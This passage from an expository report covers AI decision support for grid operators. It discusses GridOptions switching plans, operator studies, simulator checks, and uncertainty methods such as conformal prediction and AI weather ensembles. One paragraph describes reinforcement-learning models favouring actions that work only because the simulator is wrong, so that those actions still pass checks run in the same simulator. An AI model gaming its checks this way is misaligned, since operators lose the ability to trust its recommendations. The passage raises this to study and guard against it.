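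In the experiments, people who received such evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They also rejected correct output slightly more often than those who received recommendations.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. An operator preparing for the next day clearly meets these conditions, but a dispatcher with five minutes does not. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

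### How GridOptions produces its plans

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, built GridOptions to help operators prepare for the next day. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt network where demand for new solar connections has risen sharply. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's forecast flows will overload any lines, and they can wait about an hour for the results. Each plan the tool produces specifies how the substations should be connected in every hour of the day.

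The software works in five steps:

1. It calculates the line loads for every permitted arrangement in every hour, both with all equipment working and after each single failure. To do this quickly, it uses a simplification called DC load flow, which ignores losses and voltage differences. The designers exclude arrangements with more than three open busbar switches, and those in which one failure would split the grid.
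2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches, while making sure that every hour has several to choose from.
3. It assigns random weights to the objectives, such as low line loads and few changes, and finds the sequences of arrangements with the lowest total cost. It then repeats this with many other weights.
4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, including the best on each objective and the best on average. This usually leaves 20 to 30 plans.
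5. It recalculates the line loads for these plans with the full alternating-current equations in PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that operators already use.

The random weights affect which plan scores best. Suppose one plan keeps the same arrangement all day, while another changes it twice and lowers the highest line load by 10 percentage points for six hours. The second plan gains 60 points for the lower load. With a penalty of 20 points per change, it scores 20 points higher than the first plan, but with a penalty of 40 it scores 20 points lower. Trying many weights produces plans for operators with different priorities, so they don't have to agree on the penalty for switching beforehand.

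The operator sees a table with each plan's highest line load in every hour, the number of substations it changes and the number of open busbar switches. The table marks loads above the warning thresholds in yellow and red, and includes the normal arrangement, with all busbars joined, for comparison. For any hour, the operator can look up the load on each line after each possible failure and see the new switch positions drawn in the same style as in the control system.

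GridOptions is only partly a form of evaluative AI, though Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it one. It shows the strengths and weaknesses of many options and leaves the choice to the operator. But Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based on work at TenneT, notes that operators can't ask the tool to evaluate an idea of their own, which is what Prudence would do first.

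None of the five steps needs a neural network, and the designers mention machine learning only as one way to make later versions faster. GridOptions is therefore better evidence about checking plans than about trusting an opaque model, but operators could check a neural network's plan in the same way.

### Why simplicity is an objective

Two of the tool's five objectives concern line loads. The other three simplify plans by limiting how often the arrangement changes during the day, how many busbar switches are open, and how many switches must move at each change.

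Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*). Separating busbars also moves the grid away from the fully connected state that operators know best.

The other reason is that operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it, and 20 to 30 new plans every evening could overwhelm them. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist. The software tested the same plans against each day's forecast, and the team updated the list about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. A fixed list may not contain the best plan for an unusual day, but the designers found that even simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

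GridOptions penalises complex plans, much as Rudin's search for short models penalises complex models. Operators can therefore understand what they are about to do to the grid without looking at how the software found the plan.

### What the user study measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied GridOptions with eight senior operators, its only users at the time. All eight answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three then did a longer session and rated the tool's usability and workload. The researchers chose two of the three for doing very well on the tasks and the third for doing less well.

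| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

The usability score is excellent, but it comes from only three people. Task success is better evidence that operators can use the tool. No participant failed a task. Four needed no help, two had a question only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

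The three recorded operators worked in almost exactly the same way. They looked at the normal arrangement, found the overloaded hours and lines, compared the alternatives and checked the loads under the plan they preferred. They sometimes skipped the drawing of the switch positions because they already knew the switching actions. This saves time with a familiar plan, but an operator who always skipped the drawing wouldn't notice if the plan had changed.

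The trust score is harder to interpret. The group had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them, but saw potential in them. A score of 69 could be too high or too low depending on how reliable GridOptions is, which a questionnaire can't measure.

The largest gap is that the tool never gave poor advice during the study. The case for GridOptions depends on operators' ability to recognise a bad plan, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this. They also didn't compare decisions made with and without the tool, or put the operators under stress.

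A follow-up study could include a plan that depends on a switch under maintenance. Even if all eight operators noticed, this would be weak evidence that they reliably catch faulty plans, because operators who catch only 70 percent of such plans would all catch this one about one time in 17 (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). Each operator would therefore have to see several faulty plans.

Koster's observations are somewhat reassuring. He watched TenneT operators during two half-shifts and saw them compare several systems before acting, because they were responsible for the outcome. They also compared the suggestions from GridOptions with their own judgement. But these checks took considerable time and effort, and two half-shifts are too short to show how often operators catch mistakes this way.

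### Plans that the search never found

An operator can check every plan on a list and still miss a better one that isn't on it. GridOptions can miss good plans because it tries only a limited number of random weights. Groeneveld and colleagues, a team from TenneT and its partners, developed a method that finds every best trade-off. A plan qualifies if no other plan is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The objectives are the highest line load after any single failure, the number of open busbar switches, the number of changes during the day and the hours spent outside the normal arrangement.

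The method is fast because good plans rarely switch arrangements. With 100 arrangements available in each of 24 hours, there are 100²⁴ = 10⁴⁸ possible sequences. But a plan with at most three changes divides the day into at most four blocks, and there are only 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways to do that. For each block, the program looks for the arrangement with the lowest peak load, and it separately considers keeping the normal arrangement.

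For a very congested day on the Dutch grid, this took less than three minutes once the line loads were available. The method found plans with few changes and no overloads. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by altering them at random, had missed these plans.

With the complete set of trade-offs, the operator can check whether a simpler plan exists, which no simulation of a single plan could show. However, the guarantee covers only the permitted arrangements, the chosen limits on switching and the forecast given to the program. It also depends on DC load flow, so voltages and stability still need separate checks. Groeneveld and colleagues didn't compare their method with GridOptions, so it isn't clear how many good plans the older tool misses.

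### When there is no time to simulate

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a similar tool that two European grid operators are evaluating. Planners have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions in Germany and aim for less than 30 in Belgium, so the designers allow the software at most 15. The software checks its proposals with the full alternating-current equations but leaves short-circuit and stability studies to the operators. Belgian operators would have about 15 minutes for those studies and everything else. If the software proposed 20 plans, they would have about 45 seconds for each, so an operator would probably study two or three properly and ignore the rest.

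Koster describes an emergency at TenneT in which a line reached 110 percent of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem, and then 120 percent. The senior operator simulated two switching options in the control system and rejected both. He then simulated isolating part of the network, which removed the overload but violated the N-1 rule. He accepted this as a temporary fix while he arranged for producers to reduce their output. He had time to check three ideas of his own, but he could hardly have looked through 30 plans from a tool.

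Faster simulation makes it easier for operators to check recommendations. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that ReFlow, which TenneT put into production in March 2026, runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster than its predecessor and has cut calculation times from minutes to seconds. An air traffic controller with 30 seconds to decide would still struggle to set up a simulation and read the result. For such decisions, people must test the possible responses in advance, as TenneT does with its shortlist.

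### When the simulator shares the model's errors

The last step in GridOptions can catch mistakes caused by DC load flow because it uses PowerFactory, which solves fuller equations. But both calculations rely on the same grid data and forecast. If the database lists a line's limit as 400 megawatts when the true limit is 350, a load of 380 will pass both checks.

Shared errors can make a check much less valuable than it appears. Suppose 5 percent of plans are faulty and the simulator catches 90 percent of faults of the kinds it can detect. If it can detect every kind, only 0.5 percent of plans are faulty and still approved. If half of the faults come from shared data and are invisible to it, it misses all of those (2.5 percent of plans) and a tenth of the rest (0.25 percent). The total is then 2.75 percent, more than five times as high.

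The problem can be worse for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. If operators then check the model's recommendations in the same simulator, those actions will pass the check too.

A check against live measurements is more independent. The GridOptions designers recommend adding one in later versions, using current data and the control system's calculations. It would expose a bad forecast but could miss a wrong line limit if the control system has the same figure.

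### When the plan depends on a forecast

The emergency that Koster observed began because a power plant was producing 70 megawatts after announcing that it would produce none. No simulation the evening before could have revealed this, because simulating a plan shows only that it works if the forecast is right. Suppose a line can carry 350 megawatts and the forecast load is 300, or 86 percent of the limit. If all of the extra 70 megawatts flow through that line, the load rises to 370, or 106 percent of the limit.

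The designers of GridOptions describe day-ahead data as "usually flawed". Operators can reduce the risk of relying on it by testing each plan against several forecasts and choosing one that works in most of them. Koster also designed a display that tracks chosen plans as new forecasts arrive, so operators can see when a plan stops being sufficient. Two experts at TenneT found the idea promising, but no operators have tested it.

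### When checking can replace interpretability

An operator choosing tomorrow's switching plan can largely rely on checking the software's plan instead of understanding how the software found it. It is clear what to check, a simulator can test a plan much faster than a person could find one, and there is time to try another if the first fails.

But somebody has to understand the check itself. In the earlier example with two busbars, a simulator that reported only line loads would have shown no problem with opening the switch, and only an operator who knew about this limitation would have checked the city's reserves.

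Developers and certifiers also need more than a check of each plan, because one good plan is little evidence that the next will be good. This matters most when software acts before anyone can check its output, because people must test the software or mathematically prove its limits in advance.

Forecasts are the hardest recommendations to check, because there is nothing to simulate until the day arrives. Some understanding of the model still helps. For example, an operator who knows that a solar forecast depends on satellite images can notice that the latest image is three hours old. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on the model's past accuracy and its reported uncertainty.

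## What a model can report about its own uncertainty

An operator who relies on a day-ahead forecast needs to know how wrong it might be. Many models can provide an estimate of this with each output, as a probability, a range or a set of possible outcomes. Engineers can check the accuracy of these estimates against what happened, even if they can't understand how the model works.

### Randomness and ignorance

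Suppose a utility's demand model has learned from 500 winter days at about 5 °C and only two at about −12 °C. At 5 °C its forecasts are typically off by 600 megawatts because people stay home, cook late or leave work early for reasons that none of its inputs record. Another 500 such days would hardly reduce these errors. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. At −12 °C, a few more days of data would improve the forecasts a lot. The uncertainty there is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives the example of a gambler who must choose between roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. The gambler could learn a wheel's odds by watching it for long enough, but still couldn't predict where the ball would land next.

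If random errors of 600 megawatts are normal, an operator can plan for them by holding enough reserve to cover them. When the model lacks knowledge, the size of the likely error is also uncertain, so a reserve based on past errors may be too small. It then makes more sense for the operator to seek more information, for example by asking a forecaster or comparing a second model, and to postpone anything that would be hard to reverse, such as taking a line out of service for maintenance.

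The boundary between randomness and missing knowledge depends on the model. If a utility adds school holidays to the inputs of its demand model, some of the variation that looked random becomes predictable. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore treats the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining an analysis. It adds a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the model has the right variables. For example, a demand model with no input for data centres gives no warning that a large one will connect next week.

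*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for many more than two concepts. The distinction is still useful in a control room because the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different actions, but software can't measure them as cleanly as the definitions suggest.

### Whether stated probabilities come true

To measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, engineers group past forecasts by their stated probability and count what followed. Here are made-up results for 1,000 warnings that a power line would overload:

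| Stated probability | Warnings | Overloads | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| 30% | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| 50% | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| 70% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of warnings in each row. Here it is only 3.4 percentage points. But when the model gives a probability of 90 percent, which is when an operator is most likely to act, it is off by 20 points. Chance can't explain that gap, since a calibrated model would have had about 45 overloads in the last row, give or take two. The 5-point gap in the middle row could easily be chance.

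Engineers can check a prediction interval by its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 90 percent interval should contain about 90 percent of outcomes. For an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same moment, they can use a rank histogram. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and record where the outcome falls among them each time. Fifty forecasts leave 51 possible positions, and each should occur equally often if the ensemble is calibrated. If outcomes fall below or above all the forecasts too often, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is too narrow.

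Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A model that gave the same range every day, based on the whole year's demand, could be perfectly calibrated and tell an operator nothing about tomorrow. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, which means narrow ranges. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both. For an ensemble it is

(average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

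where the second average includes each member's zero distance from itself, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecast gives a wind speed of 10 metres per second, while a two-member ensemble gives 8 and 12. If the wind turns out to be 12, the single forecast scores 2 and the ensemble scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the wind is 10, the single forecast scores 0 and the ensemble still scores 1. The ensemble therefore does better over time only if the wind really is that unpredictable.

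### Ensembles, Bayesian approximations and quantiles

One way to build an ensemble is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. If each network gives a central forecast and its own estimate of the random error, the total variance is

(average of the networks' variances) + (variance of their central forecasts)

The first term estimates randomness and the second estimates ignorance. Suppose five networks each estimate a typical random error of 600 megawatts. On a day at 5 °C, their forecasts run from 41,600 to 42,400 megawatts in steps of 200, and the total typical error is about 660 megawatts. At −12 °C, their forecasts run from 46,000 to 54,000 megawatts in steps of 2,000, and the total is about 2,900 megawatts, almost all of it from disagreement between the networks.

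This works only if the networks disagree when they lack data. Networks with the same design and training records can share a mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that such bias makes the usual methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty and overestimate randomness. A case that calls for caution then looks to an operator like ordinary noise.

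Bayesian methods give every weight in a network a range of plausible values instead of a single one, and narrow these ranges as data arrive. An exact calculation is impractical for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. In the Laplace approximation, they train the network normally and then fit a bell curve around the final weights. The curve is wide for weights that could change without making the predictions much worse. Another method runs the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time. Both methods produce a kind of ensemble that needs less computation than an ordinary one but can share its weaknesses.

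A quantile forecast directly predicts a point in the range of outcomes, such as the level that demand should stay below 95 percent of the time. Training uses a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95 percent level, demand 100 megawatts above the forecast adds 95 to the penalty, and demand 100 megawatts below it adds 5. The total is smallest when about one outcome in 20 is above the forecast. Forecasts at the 5 and 95 percent levels together form a 90 percent interval. But training fits these levels only to past data, and *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) notes that this doesn't ensure that the intervals reach their stated coverage in use.

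### An interval from 19 past errors

Conformal prediction corrects this by using errors on cases that the model didn't see in training. It works with any model. Suppose a utility wants a 90 percent interval around tomorrow's peak demand and has 19 such errors. Sorted by size, in megawatts and ignoring their sign, they are:

40, 90, 130, 180, 220, 270, 310, 360, 420, 480, 530, 610, 680, 760, 850, 940, 1,060, 1,200, 1,900

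With n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width of the interval is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 19 and the target is 90%, so k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 1,200 megawatts, so a forecast of 42,000 megawatts gives an interval from 40,800 to 43,200.

Tomorrow's error will be the 20th. If tomorrow is no different in kind from the other 19 days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90 percent. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed, so even a poor model gets a valid interval, though a very wide one.

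The interval has at least a 90 percent probability of containing the outcome if the 20 days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Nineteen mild October days and a freezing January day are not exchangeable, because the January day is easy to tell apart from the others.

More data make the guarantee more dependable. The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the utility could have collected. About one utility in 12 using this method would get an interval that covers less than 80 percent of future days. With 999 past errors, coverage would nearly always be within two or three percentage points of the target. Very high targets also require many past errors. A utility that wants to cover 999 outcomes in 1,000, as a control room might when setting reserve, needs at least 999 past errors. With fewer, the method gives an infinitely wide interval.

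*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* cites earlier work by Kath and Ziel in which conformal intervals with a 90 percent target covered between 89.5 and 90.3 percent of electricity prices, while a standard method based on quantiles covered 80.9 percent. The conformal intervals had to be wider to include the prices that the other method missed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

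A prediction interval can meet its coverage target over a year and still fail when the grid is stressed. Suppose 5 percent of the hours in a year are stressed, and the interval contains the true value in only half of them. If it contains the true value in 92 percent of the other hours, its overall coverage is still about 90 percent. Someone who saw only the annual figure would not know that the interval had failed in 219 stressed hours.

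One remedy is to give more weight to past errors from similar conditions. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) did this for renewable generation with an 80 percent coverage target. The standard conformal method widened the original intervals by nearly the same amount at every hour, although they were already wide around midday. The weighted version often narrowed the midday intervals and still kept coverage close to 80 percent at every hour, slightly above at peak hours and slightly below at others. This works for hours of the day because there are hundreds of past examples of each hour, but a utility has few past ice storms, and weighting can't make up for the missing data.

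Distribution shift is a different problem because it breaks the assumption itself. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) simulated a series whose average suddenly jumped. The basic method's coverage fell from its 90 percent target to about 84 percent. A version that used a window of the calibration data had 81 percent coverage, because its errors still came from before the jump.

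Real demand can shift in several ways at once. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) lists seasonal change, sudden changes in the weather, volatility that rises and falls, and recurring patterns, and warns that a method designed for one of these may not be enough. New equipment also shifts demand, since a region that installs thousands of heat pumps will respond differently to the same cold day.

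### Intervals that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the interval after every outcome. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate a that changes at each step:

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 90 percent target and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.10 to 0.082, which makes the next interval wider. Each success raises the rate by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss.

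*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains that this method controls coverage over the long run for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. The guarantee is weak, however, because a useless rule that gave an unlimited interval nine times and an empty one the tenth time would also cover 90 percent of outcomes. The method reacts only after a miss, and six misses in a row would push the working rate in this example below zero, which would make the interval unlimited.

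The results on energy data are good on average. In the simulation with the sudden jump, adaptive conformal inference kept its coverage near 90 percent. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* reports that a related method raised coverage in European day-ahead electricity markets from about 74 percent to its target of 80 percent.

*DistMatch* (2026) compared several methods for producing prediction intervals for electricity consumption, with a target of covering 85 percent of outcomes. With one of the forecasting models, the standard conformal method covered 90 percent. DistMatch, which allows for shifts and abrupt changes, covered 88 percent with intervals less than half as wide. Another method designed for time series covered only 80 percent.

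A method with good average coverage can still miss many times in a row. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tested six adaptive methods on about six weeks of half-hourly electricity demand from New South Wales in the 1990s. Overall coverage was between 92.7 and 95 percent, but the longest run of misses was one half-hour for the best method and seven for the worst, so with the worst method demand stayed outside the stated range for three and a half hours. Another method had an infinite average width, so at least one of its intervals had no limit. Operators choosing between such methods should check the longest run of misses as well as the coverage.

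### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An adaptive interval adjusts only after errors appear. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to give a warning beforehand by comparing each new case with the training data. The simplest kind checks whether every input is within its past range. That would catch a temperature of 41 °C in a region that has never passed 38 °C, but not a sunny, windless, freezing afternoon on a public holiday, when each input is normal and only the combination is new. Better detectors measure the distance to the most similar past cases, or the disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

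The ranking argument from conformal prediction also gives a way to set the alarm threshold. A familiar day has a 1 in 100 chance of being further from the training data than all of 99 other familiar days. But false alarms can still outnumber real ones. An hourly detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives about 87 false alarms a year. If ten hours a year are unfamiliar and the detector catches eight, about one alarm in 12 is real.

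There is less evidence from working infrastructure here than for intervals, and general experiments are a reason for caution. An article on language-model agents, also titled *Position* (2025), cites a study in which scores meant to measure randomness detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as scores meant to measure ignorance. The scores can therefore be useful as alarms, but a high "epistemic" score doesn't prove to an operator that the model lacks data.

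Some shifts leave the inputs looking normal. If a new tariff leads thousands of drivers to charge their cars at midnight, the temperature, date and hour still look normal, but the demand that goes with them has changed. A detector that checks only the inputs will miss this, so the utility has to compare forecasts with metered demand or know about the tariff.

### Weather forecasts from a neural network

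Weather forecasting offers the best example of an opaque model with useful uncertainty estimates. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run an ensemble called the IFS, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. In July 2025, it also began operating AIFS ENS, an ensemble that uses a neural network and produces 51 forecasts in each run (ECMWF, 2025).

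Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the network has 229 million weights. Nobody can read from these how it gets from today's weather to next week's. It learned mainly from 38 years of reconstructed past weather, and random noise inside the network makes each forecast different. Earlier networks learned to minimise squared error, which favours a smooth average of the possible outcomes. This made the members of an ensemble too similar and their probabilities unreliable. ECMWF instead trained AIFS ENS on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), producing two forecasts at a time and scoring them together. The score improves when the forecasts are close to the real weather and when they differ from each other by the right amount.

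*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS also runs ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

How well calibrated the AIFS ensemble is depends on what one measures. Lang and Magnusson found it too wide for many conditions higher in the atmosphere. They suspect this is because it starts from variations designed for the IFS, which makes larger errors. Near the ground, Kocsis and Baran found both the AIFS and IFS ensembles much too narrow when they compared wind forecasts with measurements at 9,246 weather stations between September and November 2025. The range from the lowest to the highest of 50 members should contain 49 outcomes in 51, or 96 percent, but both ensembles' ranges contained fewer. By CRPS, AIFS was about 4 percent worse than the IFS, and both were worse than a simple forecast made from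 each station's last 50 observations.

A standard correction removed most of this problem. At each station, Kocsis and Baran fitted a new distribution with

centre = a + b² × (ensemble average)

variance = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

and estimated a, b, c and d again each day from the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts were significantly better than the simple one up to 11 days ahead, and the two systems became almost equally good after the first few days. Some narrowness remained. The correction uses only forecasts and measurements, so a utility with an anemometer at its wind farm could make it too, without any access to the network. It would need to keep doing so, because the right correction changes with the season.

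ECMWF has also had to deal with a distribution shift that it caused itself. AIFS ENS starts from an estimate of current weather that the IFS provides. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, it found that the existing network performed worse with the new estimates. Engineers trained a second version of the network partly on trial data from the new IFS, and ECMWF replaced both the IFS and the network on 12 May 2026. They could retrain the network before the switch because they controlled the upgrade and tested it in advance. A grid operator can't prepare in this way if its weather supplier changes its model without notice.

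### Record heat, cyclones and heavy rain

Grid operators care most about extremes, for which any model has the fewest examples. Researchers have often reported that neural networks underestimate record-breaking weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that many of these studies made an unfair comparison between networks trained to predict an average and a single run of a physics model. An average is bound to be less extreme than a single run.

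Their own study compared whole ensembles' forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 25 percent better than that of the IFS, a physics-based ensemble. The researchers also counted records, meaning temperatures above any at the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. They divided the number of records observed by the number the forecasts implied, which gives 1 for a calibrated ensemble. The ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for the IFS, so the IFS forecasts implied only about two-thirds of the records that occurred. After a statistical correction, the IFS implied too many records, with a ratio of 0.72.

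Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble predicted, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. Even a calibrated ensemble would miss record temperatures more often than ordinary ones, because days that set records are more likely to have been hotter than forecast.

The AI models' lead is smaller against thermometer readings. At weather stations, the two Google ensembles in the study missed about half of the records, and the IFS missed 62 to 63 percent. The main results instead used ECMWF's own gridded estimate of the weather, which contained about 796,000 records. An older reconstruction contained about 623,000, and the two agreed on only 317,000. Measured against the older reconstruction, the AI models no longer had a consistent advantage. The study also covers only one year and one variable.

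Other evidence on heat supports this. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that ECMWF's AIFS performed best in extreme heat among the models tested. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models have higher potential accuracy than physics-based models on record-breaking events.

Extreme wind and rain are harder to forecast than heat. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, on tropical cyclones. It gave better probabilities than the IFS for the location of about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and its rank histograms still showed calibration errors. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps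 in April 2025, both ECMWF ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but then underestimated it, AIFS ENS by more. A grid operator could therefore trust these ensembles more for heat-driven demand than for the strongest gusts on a power line.

### How grid operators use the numbers

Most grid operators that use weather ensembles still get them from physics-based models, then use machine learning to turn the weather forecasts into power forecasts. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft for consultation, describes wind and solar forecasts that use ensembles from ECMWF and Britain's Met Office. Staff see the results on dashboards as prediction intervals. The draft mentions AI weather models only as a future opportunity. A practical reason, according to Rohwer (2026) in *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production*, a talk from the forecasting company emsys, is that AI weather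 models still lack some of the variables that power forecasts need and are not detailed enough in space and time.

A review for a British solar project, summarised by the Energy Networks Association, found that ensembles made single forecasts 5 percent more accurate and reduced large errors by up to 12 percent. Reeze, van Es and Schilders (2026), in *Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts*, fed quantiles from physics-based ensembles into load forecasts for the Dutch network company Alliander. This improved accuracy, calibration and peak detection, but they found it difficult to keep the weather variables consistent with each other. For example, high quantiles for sunshine and rain may each be plausible but seldom occur together.

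The main use of the resulting intervals is to set reserve. Under a fixed rule, the control room has to hold a cautious amount every day, but with a forecast of uncertainty it can hold less when uncertainty is low and more when it is high. By NESO's own estimate, this could reduce its average reserve by 400 megawatts and save £2.5 million a month, with fewer periods in which reserve runs short. The saving depends on calibration, because if the intervals are too narrow, the control room will hold too little reserve and save money by taking on extra risk. *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, also uses machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty to set reserve requirements.

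The *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) from AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, use quantile regression to estimate how much too high the forecast of spare capacity might be, at 95 percent confidence. The inputs include temperature, sunshine, expected wind and solar output, the current error in the demand forecast and the time of year. AEMO can issue the middle of its three levels of warning when forecast reserves are below this estimate or the loss of the largest single source of supply, whichever is greater. Suppose the largest generator supplies 700 megawatts, the model's estimate is 900 and forecast reserves are 800. The grid could survive the loss of the generator, but AEMO can still warn the market because the forecast may be too high by more than 800 megawatts.

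AEMO retrains the model every quarter, usually on about five years of data, and reviews the confidence level at least once a year. It also limits the result to protect the market from absurd warnings if the software malfunctions. In New South Wales, the result can't exceed about 759 megawatts half an hour ahead or 2,652 megawatts two to three days ahead. For periods up to 18 hours ahead, it can rise by only 19 megawatts from one run to the next. But these limits would also hold back a large but correct increase if a sudden change in the weather made the forecast much less certain than usual.

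## Whether an uncertainty report can replace an explanation

AEMO can use an estimate of its forecast error to warn the Australian market, and a controller can act on the estimate without studying the model that produced it. A utility might therefore question whether explanations are worth paying for.

### Three views of uncertainty and explanation

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that researchers have treated explanation as the only way to make a model transparent. An estimate of uncertainty can show whether a model is wrong or knows too little for the task, which an explanation may not. Their example is a tool for diagnosing breast cancer that passes a case to a doctor whenever its estimated chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. If the tool overestimates that chance, it wastes doctors' time on cases it would have got right. If it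 underestimates the chance, some patients get treatment they don't need and others miss treatment they do. Bhatt and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition for using uncertainty this way. They call uncertainty a complement to explanation in their summary and an alternative in their introduction, but their argument doesn't require it to be an alternative.

The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine, argues that where people know little about causes, they should rely on careful tests of whether something works and not give up accuracy for a model they can understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they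 believed this would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. London's argument is about accuracy, but it also applies to stated probabilities, which engineers can test in much the same way.

London's conditions are that regulators restrict a model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, and that audits continue once it is in use. His argument also depends on the causes being unknown, and he contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can calculate why a bridge will stand. Infrastructure has both kinds of problem. The laws of electric circuits determine how power divides between two lines, so an operator can reasonably expect a switching plan to be explained in those terms. No comparable law gives the number of people who will turn on an air conditioner at six o'clock, so demand forecasting is more like medicine. A review of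 the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reaches a more limited conclusion than London's. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

Another view is that neither uncertainty estimates nor explanations can replace the other. The US standards institute NIST comes close to this view, because it asks for both in its principles for explainable AI. A small example in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) supports half of this view, that explanations cannot replace uncertainty estimates. To adapt the example to a solar farm, suppose that output equals the expected sunshine X plus a random error whose typical size is Z, the patchiness of the clouds.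 The average forecast depends only on X, so ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit and Z none. But an operator needs to know Z to decide how much reserve to hold.

Two models can both forecast demand of 41,000 to 43,000 megawatts, one from tomorrow's forecast temperature and the other from last week's demand. If the weather forecast changes overnight, only the first model's output will change, but an operator could not tell this from the ranges.

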